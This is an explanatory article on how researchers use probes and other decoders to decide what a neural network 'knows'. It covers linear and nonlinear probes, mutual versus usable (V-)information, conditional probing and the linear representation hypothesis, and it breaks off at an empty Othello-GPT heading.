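# Which Decoder Should Define What a Neural Network Knows

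## Why does a claim about what a network knows depend on a decoder?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetical steps. Training on examples sets the numbers, or weights, that govern those steps. No programmer writes down what the network learns, and nobody can find it out by reading the code. When researchers claim that a network "knows" something, such as that a sentence has a plural subject, they usually rely on a decoder, a second function that takes numbers from inside the network and guesses the property in question. If its guesses are right often enough, the researchers credit the network with the knowledge. Different decoders can give different results on the same network, so the claim is incomplete until the researchers specify which decoders they allowed.

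### Layers and activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens (whole words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to them. One part of each layer, attention, moves information between tokens, and another part transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a final step converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The numbers a network computes at a given layer for a given input are called its activations at that layer, or its representation of that input.

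*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) mainly uses Pythia-70m, a small open model with 6 layers and vectors of 512 numbers. The model splits "The man I saw yesterday" into five tokens, so each layer produces 2,560 activations for that phrase. Larger models have more layers and longer vectors. The six models in *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) range from 12 to 64 layers.

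These numbers are unlabeled, and looking at them one at a time seldom helps. Solinsky and Pakhomov describe an image classifier in which a single unit responded strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. What a network has computed tends to be spread over many numbers, so a researcher needs some function to recover it.

### How a probing experiment works

The most common decoder is a probe, which researchers train on labelled examples while keeping the network fixed. Belinkov (2021) sets out the general procedure in *Probing Classifiers*. The following steps apply it to decoding whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural.

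The researcher freezes the network's weights so that training the probe cannot change the network being measured. They then run a few hundred sentence beginnings through the network and save the activations at one layer and one token, such as the last token. Each saved vector gets a label, "singular" or "plural", from a human or a grammar, independently of the network. The researcher trains the probe on some of the labelled vectors and tests it on the rest, because a probe can score well on examples it has merely memorised.

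A linear probe scores the property by a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅₁₂h₅₁₂ + c

Here the h's are the activations, and training sets the w's and c so that plural subjects score above zero and singular ones below. A nonlinear probe can combine activations in more complex ways. It is typically a small neural network with one or two layers between the activations and the guess.

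A probe's accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8% and asks whether that is high or low. If 85% of the test sentences had singular subjects, always guessing "singular" would do nearly as well. Some researchers therefore also train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights, to see how much of the score depends on what the network learned.

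Before training selects a probe, the researcher chooses the set of probes it can select from, called the decoder family, and this choice matters more. One family contains all weighted sums of 512 activations. Another contains all networks with a hidden layer of 100 units, which can draw far more complicated boundaries between "singular" and "plural". A poor score can therefore mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough to extract it (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

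### One sentence, four standards

Suppose a network has processed "The keys to the cabinet" and has to supply the next word, which in correct English is "are". Does the network know, at some middle layer, that the subject is plural?

Suppose only two of its activations at the last word are relevant to the question. The first, *a*, is +1 if the nearest noun is plural and −1 if it is singular. The second, *b*, is +1 if the subject and the nearest noun have the same number and −1 if they differ. This gives four kinds of sentence.

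| Sentence beginning | a | b | Subject | a × b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinets | +1 | +1 | plural | +1 |
| The keys to the cabinet | −1 | −1 | plural | +1 |
| The key to the cabinets | +1 | −1 | singular | −1 |
| The key to the cabinet | −1 | +1 | singular | −1 |

A linear probe needs weights for which w₁a + w₂b + c is positive in the first two rows and negative in the last two. The first two rows require w₁ + w₂ + c > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + c > 0, and adding these gives c > 0. The last two rows give c < 0 in the same way. No weights satisfy both, so the best linear probe gets three of the four rows right. Judged by a linear probe, the network has at most partial knowledge of the distinction between the two pairs of rows.

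A nonlinear probe classifies all four cases correctly, and it needs only two hidden units. One outputs a + b when that is positive and zero otherwise, and the other does the same with −a − b. Their sum is 2 for every plural subject and 0 for every singular one, so by this standard the network knows whether the subject is singular or plural.

Another test is to run the network's own later layers, which process these activations on the way to the output, and see which verb they produce. Suppose these layers use only *a*. The verb then agrees with the nearest noun, and the network produces "The keys to the cabinet is". It picks the right verb in two of the four rows, which is no better than chance, so by this test it does not know which verb is correct.

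The last standard is a description in words from a verbalizer, a language model that takes another model's activations and describes them. Given an open request, it might produce "an unfinished phrase about furniture", which is true but omits grammatical number. Asked directly whether the subject is plural, it might well answer "yes", since a language model is expressive enough to combine two numbers. Whether the network counts as knowing the subject's number can therefore depend on the question put to the verbalizer.

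Either probe can mislead. The nonlinear probe succeeded by combining *a* and *b*, which this network never does. Concluding from its score that the network had worked out the subject's number would be too generous, because it would credit the network with what the decoder or the raw input supplied. Suppose we keep the probed activations the same and change only the weights that come afterwards, so that the later layers do combine *a* and *b*. The network now picks the right verb every time, but the linear probe still gets three rows out of four because its inputs haven't changed. Relying on the linear probe would be too strict, because it would deny the network something that it computes and acts on.

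A probe's score depends on the activations and the labels, which are identical in the two versions of the network, so no probe at that layer can distinguish them.

The test sentences matter too. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* used 1,200 prompts in which the noun near the subject always had the opposite number, as in "key" with "cabinets" or "keys" with "cabinet". This is a sensible way to make agreement hard for a network, but in the invented case, a linear probe given only such pairs would score 100% by reading the nearest noun's number and predicting the opposite.

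The arrangement of *a* and *b* is deliberately awkward, and real language models are often easier to decode. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists plurality among the properties that researchers have found in linear form in the final layer of Meta's LLaMA2 7B. Even then, a linear probe's success can overstate what the network knows. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) tested linear probes for singular and plural in speech-recognition models. In the text-producing half of one such model, Whisper, accuracy was close to 100%, but it was also very high when the weights were random and the network had learned nothing. The probe probably identified the word and had learned in its own training which words are plural. Verbalizers may take a similar shortcut by reconstructing the original text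 from the activations and then answering from the text. Barez and colleagues describe this failure as severe and prevalent in existing verbalizers.

### Present, extractable, used

Much of the disagreement between the four standards comes from the word "knows", which is used for three different claims. Belinkov observes that early probing papers referred to the "quality", "readability" or "usability" of representations, often without defining these terms.

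The weakest claim is that the information is present: someone who had the activations would be less uncertain about the subject's number than someone who did not. Claude Shannon's mutual information measures by how much. Write Z for the subject's number and R for the activations. Then

I(Z; R) = H(Z) − H(Z | R)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand, in bits, and H(Z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is available. If the four rows of the table are equally common, H(Z) is one bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. Together *a* and *b* remove all of it, so the mutual information is one bit. Either of them alone removes nothing. The measure places no limit on the computation it takes to get from R to Z, and an answer that would need a century of computing counts for as much as one that a weighted sum delivers at once.

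A stronger claim is that the information is extractable, meaning that some decoder in a stated family can recover it from a realistic number of examples. Extractability is a matter of degree and depends on the family. In the invented network, probes with two hidden units can fully extract the subject's number, while linear probes can extract it only partly. Usable information measures extractability as the reduction in uncertainty that decoders from the stated family can achieve.

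A network uses a piece of information if its output would have been different had that information been different. Testing this requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the activations. Most studies of grammatical number have not included one. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) calls them agnostic about whether the networks use the encodings that the probes find.

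Solinsky and Pakhomov intervened on features that mark plural nouns, which they found by training sparse autoencoders to rewrite each activation vector as a short list of active features. When they removed such features from a plural subject, Pythia-70m produced singular verbs. But the model also marks plural nouns with other features that can be altered without affecting the verb. A decoder could read plurality from either kind of feature, but only the first kind supports a claim that the model uses that information. The corresponding singular features had less effect, which Solinsky and Pakhomov took to suggest that the model marks the plural and represents the singular as the absence of a mark. An ordinary two-way probe would be poorly suited to detecting this asymmetry because it defines "singular" as the opposite of "plural".

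Information that a decoder can extract from a network may have little effect on the network's predictions. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where the network has to close each bracket with the right partner. A linear probe recovered the nesting depth moderately well, with a correlation of 0.67 between its guesses and the true depth. Deleting the direction that the probe relied on had almost no effect on the predictions, whereas blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points. However, deleting probe-aligned directions from the vectors that set the attention scores severely disrupted attention to the right bracket. Information can apparently go unused on one route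 through a network and matter on another, so a claim that a network uses information should specify where.

### How the choice of decoder became disputed

The method came from neuroscience, where researchers were decoding what people saw from brain scans by the early 2000s (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021, *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*). Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the name "probe" and compared their probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. They kept the probes linear because the last step of an image classifier is itself linear. Others then tried more powerful decoders, and researchers disagreed about how complex a probe should be. Belinkov cites Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2018), who warned that a complex probe may infer features the network does not use, and Pimentel and colleagues (2020),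 who argued that only the most complex probe gives the best estimate of the information a network has.

Neuroscientists call the problem with unlimited decoders "decoding from the retina". Everything the brain's visual areas extract from a scene first passes through the eye, so a powerful enough decoder could identify a face from the retina's signals alone, even though the retina does not recognise faces.

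## How can processing create usable information?

Decoding from the retina illustrates the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. By this theorem, processing an input cannot increase its mutual information with a property of that input, so mutual information cannot measure what a network achieves by processing. Usable information can measure this because it includes only the information that a limited decoder can extract, and processing can make more of it extractable.

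### No layer can add mutual information

Write X for the network's input, and keep Z for the property and R for a layer's activations. If the network computes R from X alone, then

I(Z; R) ≤ I(Z; X)

*On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) contains a short proof. The information that X and R jointly carry about Z splits up in two ways:

I(Z; X) + I(Z; R | X) = I(Z; R) + I(Z; X | R)

R is determined by X, so someone who has X learns nothing more about Z from R, and the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(Z; X) is at least as large as I(Z; R). The two are equal only when R preserves all the information X contains about Z.

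The same argument applies to each layer, so information about the property never increases from one layer to the next. *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) makes this point for plain stacks of layers without attention. In a transformer, it holds for a layer's activations at all tokens taken together, but a single token's vector can gain mutual information because attention brings in material from other tokens. For example, the vector for "cabinet" initially contains no information about "keys" and may acquire some in later layers, but that information was already in the input as a whole.

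Measured by mutual information, a layer can at best lose no information, and even a useless layer can do that. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) give the example of a representation that assigns every sentence its own integer. Because the integer identifies the sentence, it has as much mutual information with any property as the representation computed by BERT, a widely studied language model. According to Hewitt and colleagues, Pimentel and colleagues (2020) concluded from the data processing inequality that probing is not meaningful. Hewitt and colleagues concluded instead that probing should not aim to estimate mutual information.

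### Information relative to a decoder family

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, keep Shannon's scheme and restrict who may do the guessing. A decoder f in their theory outputs a probability for each possible value of Z. Its penalty on an example is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the true value: 0 bits for certainty, 1 bit for a probability of one half, 3 bits for one eighth. The V-entropy of Z given R is the lowest average penalty available within the family V:

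H_V(Z | R) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f\[R\](Z)]

E is the average over examples, and "inf" is the lowest value that decoders in V reach or approach. H_V(Z) is the corresponding figure when the decoder receives an empty input. V-information is the difference between them:

I_V(R → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | R)

The decoder family V must meet one condition, which Xu and his co-authors call optional ignorance. If some decoder in V outputs certain probabilities for some input, V must also contain a decoder that outputs those probabilities for every input, including the empty one. Linear probes meet this condition because their weights can all be zero, which leaves only the constant term.

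Without this condition, information could be negative. Let Z be a fair coin toss and R a second, unrelated toss. Suppose V contains a single decoder, which predicts 50/50 on an empty input but gives 90% to heads when R is heads and 90% to tails when R is tails. Its average penalty is 1 bit without R and about 1.74 bits with R, so R would carry −0.74 bits of information about Z. If V also contains decoders that ignore R, the best of them lowers the penalty to 1 bit, and the information is zero, as it should be for unrelated variables.

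V-information equals mutual information when V contains every function. A decoder's average penalty is Shannon's H(Z | R) plus a term that measures how far its probabilities are from the true ones. That term is never negative, and it is zero for the decoder that outputs the true probabilities. An unlimited family contains that decoder, so its lowest average penalty is H(Z | R). If Z is a number and the decoders predict it using a linear formula with normally distributed error of fixed variance, V-information is proportional to R², the share of variance explained in ordinary regression.

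### Decryption

Suppose an army intercepts encrypted messages that say whether the enemy will attack. An attack and no attack are equally likely beforehand. The messages use RSA, a cipher with a public key for encrypting and a secret key for decrypting. The secret key can be derived from the public one, but only with an infeasible amount of computation. An analyst with unlimited computing power could therefore decrypt the messages, so the encrypted and decrypted texts have the same mutual information with the enemy's plans, one bit.

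Now let V be a set of ordinary language-processing functions, X the encrypted text and t the decryption algorithm. In this case, as Xu and colleagues put it,

I_V(t(X) → Z) > I_V(X → Z) ≈ 0

Decryption makes usable the information that was already present. Encryption does the opposite, so a layer can also reduce usable information without changing mutual information.

The direction of prediction matters for the same reason. Cryptographers believe that some functions are easy to compute and very hard to reverse, so a limited observer can learn a lot about h(X) from X but very little about X from h(X), even though mutual information is the same in both directions. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, tested this on a cellular automaton, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change in step according to a fixed rule. They used rule 30, which researchers believe is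 hard to reverse. Transformers trained to predict the row after eight steps reached the Shannon limit, meaning that they left no avoidable uncertainty. Transformers trained to infer the earlier row from the later one did not reach it.

The same researchers then ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. All three rules are deterministic, so in Shannon's terms the first row leaves no uncertainty about the last. The models quickly learned rule 15, which produces periodic patterns. They made no progress on rule 30 and improved slowly on rule 54 throughout training. The amount of information about the last row that the models could get from the first depended on how much of the rule's computation they could reproduce.

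Xu and his co-authors found a similar contrast in video. They generated clips of handwritten digits moving in a fully predictable way, so every pair of frames had the same mutual information and they could not use it to identify neighbouring frames. With an image-generating network as the decoder family, V-information was enough to recover the order of frames less than nine apart.

### A worked example in bits

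Let a and b be independent fair bits, and let y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. The invented network that processed "The keys to the cabinet" had this structure, because the subject was singular when exactly one of the network's two activations was +1. Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, has something similar.

A log-linear decoder is a linear probe that converts its score s into a probability for y = 1, namely 1/(1 + e^−s). Given a and b, the score is w₁a + w₂b + c. In the two cases where y is 1, the scores are w₁ + c and w₂ + c. In the two cases where y is 0, they are c and w₁ + w₂ + c. Both pairs have the same average, m. The penalty curves upwards as a function of the score, so averaging within each pair gives at least the penalty at m, and the overall average is at least

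½ [log₂(1 + e^−m) + log₂(1 + e^m)]

This is smallest at m = 0, where it equals 1 bit. Answering 50/50 every time also has a loss of 1 bit, so no log-linear decoder does better than that, and the V-information is zero.

That result is consistent with the linear probe that classified three of the four cabinet sentences correctly, because accuracy and V-information can rate the same probe differently. The score a + b − 0.5 is on the correct side of zero in three of the four cases. In the fourth, where both bits are 1, y is 0 but the decoder gives y = 1 a probability of about 82%. The penalty for that mistake is about 2.5 bits, which brings the average penalty to 1.13 bits, worse than ignoring a and b.

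Now suppose a layer computes the product ab and adds it to the activations. A log-linear decoder can use the score k(2a + 2b − 4ab − 1), which is +k when y is 1 and −k when y is 0. At k = 5 the average penalty is about 0.01 bits, and it approaches zero as k grows, so V-information has risen from 0 to 1 bit.

A two-layer decoder does not need the product, because it can compute y with two hidden units, as it could for the cabinet sentences.

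| Decoder family | Bits about y from (a, b) | Bits about y from (a, b, ab) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | 0 | 1 |
| Two-layer | 1 | 1 |
| Every function (mutual information) | 1 | 1 |

The layer performs the same computation in every row of the table, but its effect shows up only with the log-linear family. This is a reason to prefer a weak decoder for measuring what a particular layer has accomplished. It does not settle whether the network had the information before that layer, since the two-layer decoder could already extract all of it.

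Researchers disagree about how to describe such a gain. Xu and colleagues write that V-information violates the data processing inequality. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, say there is no violation, because processing makes existing information more usable without creating any. The second description is more careful, because the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and remains true of it. No such theorem holds in general for V-information, which is a different quantity.

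### When processing cannot help

For some combinations of family and processing step, a gain is impossible. Let t be the step, and suppose that for every decoder f in V, the decoder that first applies t and then f is also in V. Then

H_V(Z | X) ≤ inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f\[t(X)\](Z)] = H_V(Z | t(X))

I_V(t(X) → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | t(X)) ≤ H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X) = I_V(X → Z)

The first line holds because the decoders available for X already include those that start by applying t. The second comes from subtracting both sides of the first from H_V(Z). Applying t in advance therefore adds no usable information if the decoder family can already perform that step.

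A linear probe can include any linear step in its own weights, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. Rotating or rescaling a layer's activations therefore never helps the probe, and only a nonlinear operation, such as the product above, can increase linearly usable information. If the decoder can be any function, it can include every processing step, so the original inequality applies again. For image classification, *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) concludes that with an unrestricted choice of classifier, "there is no benefit in pre-processing the data".

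A decoder family that cannot perform a processing step itself may still gain nothing from it, as with encryption. Finzi and colleagues prove a related limit for a different measure. Theirs concerns how much content data hold for an observer with limited computing time, rather than what the data reveal about a particular property. If a short program can undo the processing step, and the observer has the extra time to run it, the step can increase that content by little more than the program's length. By contrast, a pseudorandom generator expands a short seed of k random bits into a longer string of n bits that looks random. This adds no Shannon entropy, but for an observer with realistic computing time it raises the unpredictable content by nearly n − k bits.

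Processing can help a decoder because computation is limited, and also because the decoder has to be learned from a limited number of examples. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) proves that for any finite number of training examples, some processing before classification improves accuracy, even though it would not help the best possible classifier. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines information for an agent whose beliefs come from a given set of data, and the data processing inequality fails under that definition too. V-information does not account for limited examples, because it depends on the best decoder in the family, however many examples it would take to find it.

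### Three boxes

Knowledge needs a separate definition from usable information, and Hewitt proposes one in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, a blog post based on the 2021 paper. He introduces it with an example about prime numbers. Suppose someone describes one prime as 2^k − 1 for a given k, and another as the next prime after that. Each description picks out exactly one number. Hewitt feels that he knows the first number but not the second, because finding the second one's digits would take a long search.

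Hewitt then imagines three boxes that take logical formulas as input. Each formula contains many variables that can be true or false, and the problem is to find values that make the whole formula true. This is called the satisfiability problem. Hewitt uses a version called 3SAT, for which computer scientists believe no fast general method exists, although checking a proposed solution is quick.

The gold box solves the problem by outputting a 1 or a 0 for each variable so that the formula is true whenever that is possible. The "unk" box solves it too, but outputs the words "blep" and "fren" instead of digits. A coin toss at the factory determined which word stands for which digit, so an observer has to learn the code from examples. The "id" box outputs a serial number that is different for every formula and otherwise has no structure.

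The serial number identifies the formula, so it has exactly as much mutual information with the solution as the formula does. Hewitt still says the id box knows nothing about satisfiability, because it makes the problem no easier. He credits the unk box with nearly as much knowledge as the gold box, because a very simple decoder can turn its output into the answer. He concludes that a system "knows exactly what it makes easier to predict". He thinks neural networks are often like the unk box, in that they do most of the computation and store the result in a code that nobody specified.

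This standard concerns what can be extracted from a network. Hewitt says the network need not use the information in its own predictions, because other people adapt large networks for many tasks, so what can easily be extracted may matter more than what the original network did with it. He accepts that a book has knowledge in the same sense. If critics object that better decoders would then increase a network's knowledge, he can reply that any extraction result is only a lower bound on that knowledge.

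The proposal also implies, though Hewitt does not discuss it, that an untrained network can make a property easier to predict. For example, a layer with enough nonlinear units and random weights will generally make the exclusive-or of two bits available to a linear probe. Whether the layer should be credited with this gain depends on the baseline, since it improves on the raw input but not on another random layer.

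### Subtracting a baseline

The comparison therefore needs an explicit baseline B, which might be the raw input, the network's first layer or an untrained copy of the network. Baselined probing trains one probe on the representation R and another on B, and subtracts:

score(R) − score(B)

If the score is the negative of the average penalty in bits, the result estimates I_V(R → Z) − I_V(B → Z).

Hewitt illustrates a weakness of this method with part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on. His example sentence contains the word "record" twice, as two different parts of speech. The baseline represents each word without its context, so a probe has to give both occurrences the same label, and it gets 75% of the words right. He then imagines a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when it differs from the most common one for that word, and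 is otherwise a string of zeros. A probe on this representation gets 25% right. The representation contains exactly the information the baseline lacks, yet its baselined score is −50 percentage points, which suggests that it is worthless.

Conditional probing corrects this by giving the second probe both sources:

score(B and R together) − score(B)

Together they allow 100%, so the representation adds 25 points. This result estimates the V-information I_V(R → Z | B), the usable information that R adds for someone who already has B.

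The two methods can give different results when y is the exclusive-or of two bits, a and b. Suppose a is the baseline, b is the representation, and the decoders have two layers. Each bit alone gives 0 bits of information about y, so baselined probing gives 0. Both together give 1 bit, so conditional probing gives 1. The score assigned to b then covers all the information about y, even though y also depends on a and the decoder combined the two bits. Hewitt et al. used linear probes, which cannot compute the exclusive-or of two bits.

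They applied both methods to ELMo, an early language model with a layer of context-free word vectors and two further layers that take context into account. The context-free layer was the baseline. The table gives their results in bits.

| Property | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 general tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
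| Part of speech (English tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Earlier work found more grammatical information in layer 1 than in layer 2, and baselined probing reproduced that result. Conditional probing reduces the gap for the general part-of-speech tags from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. Much of the information that layer 2 seemed to lose was already in the word vectors. In RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers above its word vectors, baselined probing suggested that part-of-speech information decays in the later layers. Hewitt and colleagues found that only the information already in the word vectors decayed, while what the network had added persisted much deeper. For named entities and sentiment, both methods showed the same pattern across layers.

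### What the guarantee for estimates covers

All these figures are estimates from samples. Mutual information is notoriously hard to estimate for long vectors, and in the satisfiability example one would have to solve the formulas just to find out that they determine the answer. Restricting the family makes estimation easier. Xu and colleagues prove that with N samples, and with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate differs from the true V-information by no more than

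4C + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

C is the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can fit pure noise in a sample of size N. For typical families, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. B is an upper bound on the absolute value of any decoder's log probability.

The guarantee is fairly loose. Suppose no decoder gives the true label a probability below 1/128, so that B is 7 bits, and set δ to 0.025 for 95% confidence. With 10,000 samples, the second term alone is 0.38 bits. Reducing it to 0.04 bits, the gap between ELMo's two layers on part of speech, would take about 900,000 samples. Actual errors are usually smaller than these worst-case limits, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

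The theorem also rests on assumptions that probing experiments often fail to meet. A log-linear decoder with unlimited weights can be arbitrarily confident in a wrong answer, so its loss has no finite bound B unless the researcher caps the weights. The samples must come from the same distribution as the cases the claim is about, so the theorem doesn't cover a probe trained on news text and applied to speech. The theorem's estimate also uses the best decoder in the family for the sample, which training a neural probe may not find, as Zhang and colleagues note. Their estimates can be slightly above or below the true value, and they treat anything under 0.01 bits as zero.

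The ELMo results contain an error of about that size. In theory, the conditional figure can never be lower than the baselined one, because a probe with access to both sources can ignore the baseline. But for sentiment in layer 1, the conditional figure is 0.17 bits and the baselined figure is 0.18.

Finally, the guarantee covers only the one family fixed in advance. Xu and his co-authors showed the effect of this limit on methods that aim to remove sensitive attributes, such as race or gender, from a representation. These methods train the representation until a particular type of neural network can no longer predict the attribute from it. On three standard datasets, they worked well against the type of network used in training, but other types could still extract the attribute.

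## What do linear probes count as known, and what do they miss?

Linear probes are an especially common decoder family. Under the linear standard, a network knows a property at a given layer if a weighted sum of that layer's activations predicts the property well on new examples. Arguments for this standard draw on the structure of neural networks and the many properties that linear probes have found.

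### Why a weighted sum?

Image classifiers and language models usually end in a linear step, which scores each possible output by a weighted sum of the last layer's activations. Alain and Bengio argue that because training penalises wrong scores, it pushes the last layer towards activations that weighted sums can separate into classes. Training does not directly push earlier layers this way, so any linear separability there is a by-product, though it still increases with depth. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, linear probes misclassified 99% of images when given the raw pixels, 77% when given activations from about halfway through the network, and 31% at the last layer tested.

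A linear probe also does little computation of its own. It can take a weighted sum of activations but cannot multiply two of them, so if it succeeds, the network has probably done most of the computation. Fitting one is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a solution worse than the best. Linear probes also make it easier to trace a computation. A transformer's activations at any layer are the sum of everything earlier components have added, so a researcher can split a linear score exactly into one contribution per component, as Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) point out in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*.

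Later layers can also use linear features more easily, because their operations start with weighted sums. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that Nanda and his co-authors suggested this as the reason linear codes are common, since one matrix multiplication lets every neuron pick out its own selection of features. Another possible reason, given in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), is that transformers regularly rescale their activation vectors to a standard size. Rescaling preserves a vector's direction but not its length, so direction stores information more reliably.

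### The linear representation hypothesis

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in activation space, and moving the activations in that direction raises the probe's score. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent features as such directions. It became prominent through word vectors, in which the difference between "king" and "queen" was roughly the same as the difference between "man" and "woman". But according to the survey by Lee and colleagues, one set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on one benchmark and fewer than 30% on a larger one.

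Researchers have since found directions for the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, the release dates of books and many other properties. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that used the hypothesis by name up to December 2025, 447 of them in 2025. They distinguish a strong version, that all features are linear directions, from a weak version, that some are.

The strong version would make linear probes a complete standard, since a failed probe would show that the network lacked the feature. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls a version of this claim "almost certainly false" for transformers, but accepts that directions approximate some features well. The weak version is much safer but doesn't cover features that nobody has tested. Lee and colleagues add that the weak version is hard to refute, because a counterexample in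 one model or dataset doesn't count against a direction found in another.

Finding a direction also does not show that the network's output depends on it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which components of two language models fed linear probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. Removing the components that fed only the probe made the probe's signal collapse but almost never changed the output, while removing those that fed only the output always changed the output and barely affected the probe.

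### Probes that survive a change of coordinates

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) arrive at linear probes without assuming anything about how networks store features. They begin with two networks that give identical output scores for every input. Their internal activations may differ, but Lee and Kondor argue that a sound probe family should be able to read the same properties from both networks.

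Let h(x) be the last-layer activations of the first network for input x, and W the matrix of weights that turns them into scores. Let h\*(x) and W\* be the same for a second network of equal width. Identical outputs mean that

W\* h\*(x) = W h(x) for every x

Suppose that neither matrix ignores any direction in the activations, and that the activations h(x) for different inputs span the whole space. Some matrix L then undoes W\*, so that L W\* is the identity. Multiplying both sides by L gives

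h\*(x) = M h(x), where M = L W

M is invertible because the activations span the space and every direction in it affects W's output. If the output step also adds a constant to each score, the activations can also be shifted, so h\*(x) = M h(x) + b, which is an affine map (a linear map plus a shift).

A probe family is stable under invertible affine maps if, for every probe f in the family and every such map g, the family also contains the probe that applies g and then f. Linear probes are stable because their weights can absorb any linear step and their constant can absorb the shift. A family limited to a few chosen activations is not. Lee and Kondor fitted a probe that used 50 chosen terms, changed the coordinates and refitted it with the same 50 positions. The refitted probe predicted far worse than a constant guess, although the change had destroyed no information.

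The theorem concerns stable families that are also finite-dimensional linear spaces, where every probe is a weighted sum of functions from a fixed, finite set. Except for the family containing only zero, each such family consists of all polynomials up to some degree. Degree 0 gives constants, degree 1 gives linear probes, and degree 2 adds squares and products of pairs of coordinates.

If a family must still contain its functions after a change of coordinates, then one that contains the square of x₁ must also contain the product x₁x₂, because replacing x₁ by x₁ + x₂ yields x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂². The hidden units of a typical neural probe, which output zero for negative inputs, cannot belong to any family that meets this requirement and is built from finitely many functions. Each unit has a kink where its input is zero, and shifting the coordinates moves the kink, so the family would need kinks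 in every possible place, which finitely many functions cannot produce.

The finiteness condition restricts the choice of probe more than the symmetry condition does. The family of two-layer neural probes with 100 hidden units stays the same under any affine change of coordinates, because the first layer can absorb the change. The theorem excludes this family only because it is not a linear space, since the sum of two such probes generally needs more than 100 hidden units, and up to 200. A researcher who limits complexity by counting hidden units can therefore accept the symmetry argument and still use neural probes.

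Lee and Kondor first tested quadratic (degree 2) probes on an artificial example. They placed two features with values of +1 or −1 in a 64-dimensional space and tested whether probes could tell if the features were equal, which is equivalent to the exclusive-or problem. Linear probes scored 50.1% and quadratic ones 100%. They then tested subject–verb agreement in three sizes of Pythia. They trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties, applied each to a subject and a verb, and trained a second decoder on the resulting 60 scores to predict whether the two words agreed in number. The table gives the results as AUROC, the probability that a decoder scores a random agreeing pair above a random disagreeing one, where chance is 0.5.

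| Pythia model | Linear decoder | Degree-2 decoder | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70m | 0.733 | 0.901 | 16.8 |
| 160m | 0.740 | 0.930 | 19.0 |
| 410m | 0.755 | 0.955 | 20.0 |

The degree-2 decoder here is a restricted quadratic built around a single product of two weighted sums. An unrestricted quadratic on the same 60 scores reached only 0.819 to 0.872 because it overfitted. Decoders trained on the raw activations were 20 to 32 points worse than the restricted one.

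These gains are good evidence that linear decoders cannot multiply, but they do little to show that Pythia has computed agreement. Agreement depends on whether two words have the same number, so it is by construction a product. Lee and Kondor paired words from different sentences to prevent the decoder from recognising the sentence. Pythia had therefore not processed the two words together, so the decoder made the comparison.

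The theoretical argument depends on a premise about the last layer, so it doesn't cover earlier layers. Lee and Kondor say that the relevant symmetries there need not be affine and might justify richer probes. Suppose one network stores two features, *a* and *b*, each +1 or −1, at a middle layer, and another stores *a* and the product *ab*. Multiplying the second network's two values gives *b*, so both networks hold the same information, and suitable later layers could give them identical outputs. A linear probe would find *b* in the first network but not in the second. Linear probes at middle layers can therefore give different results for networks with identical outputs, which fails the test used to justify them at the last layer.

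### Othello-GPT

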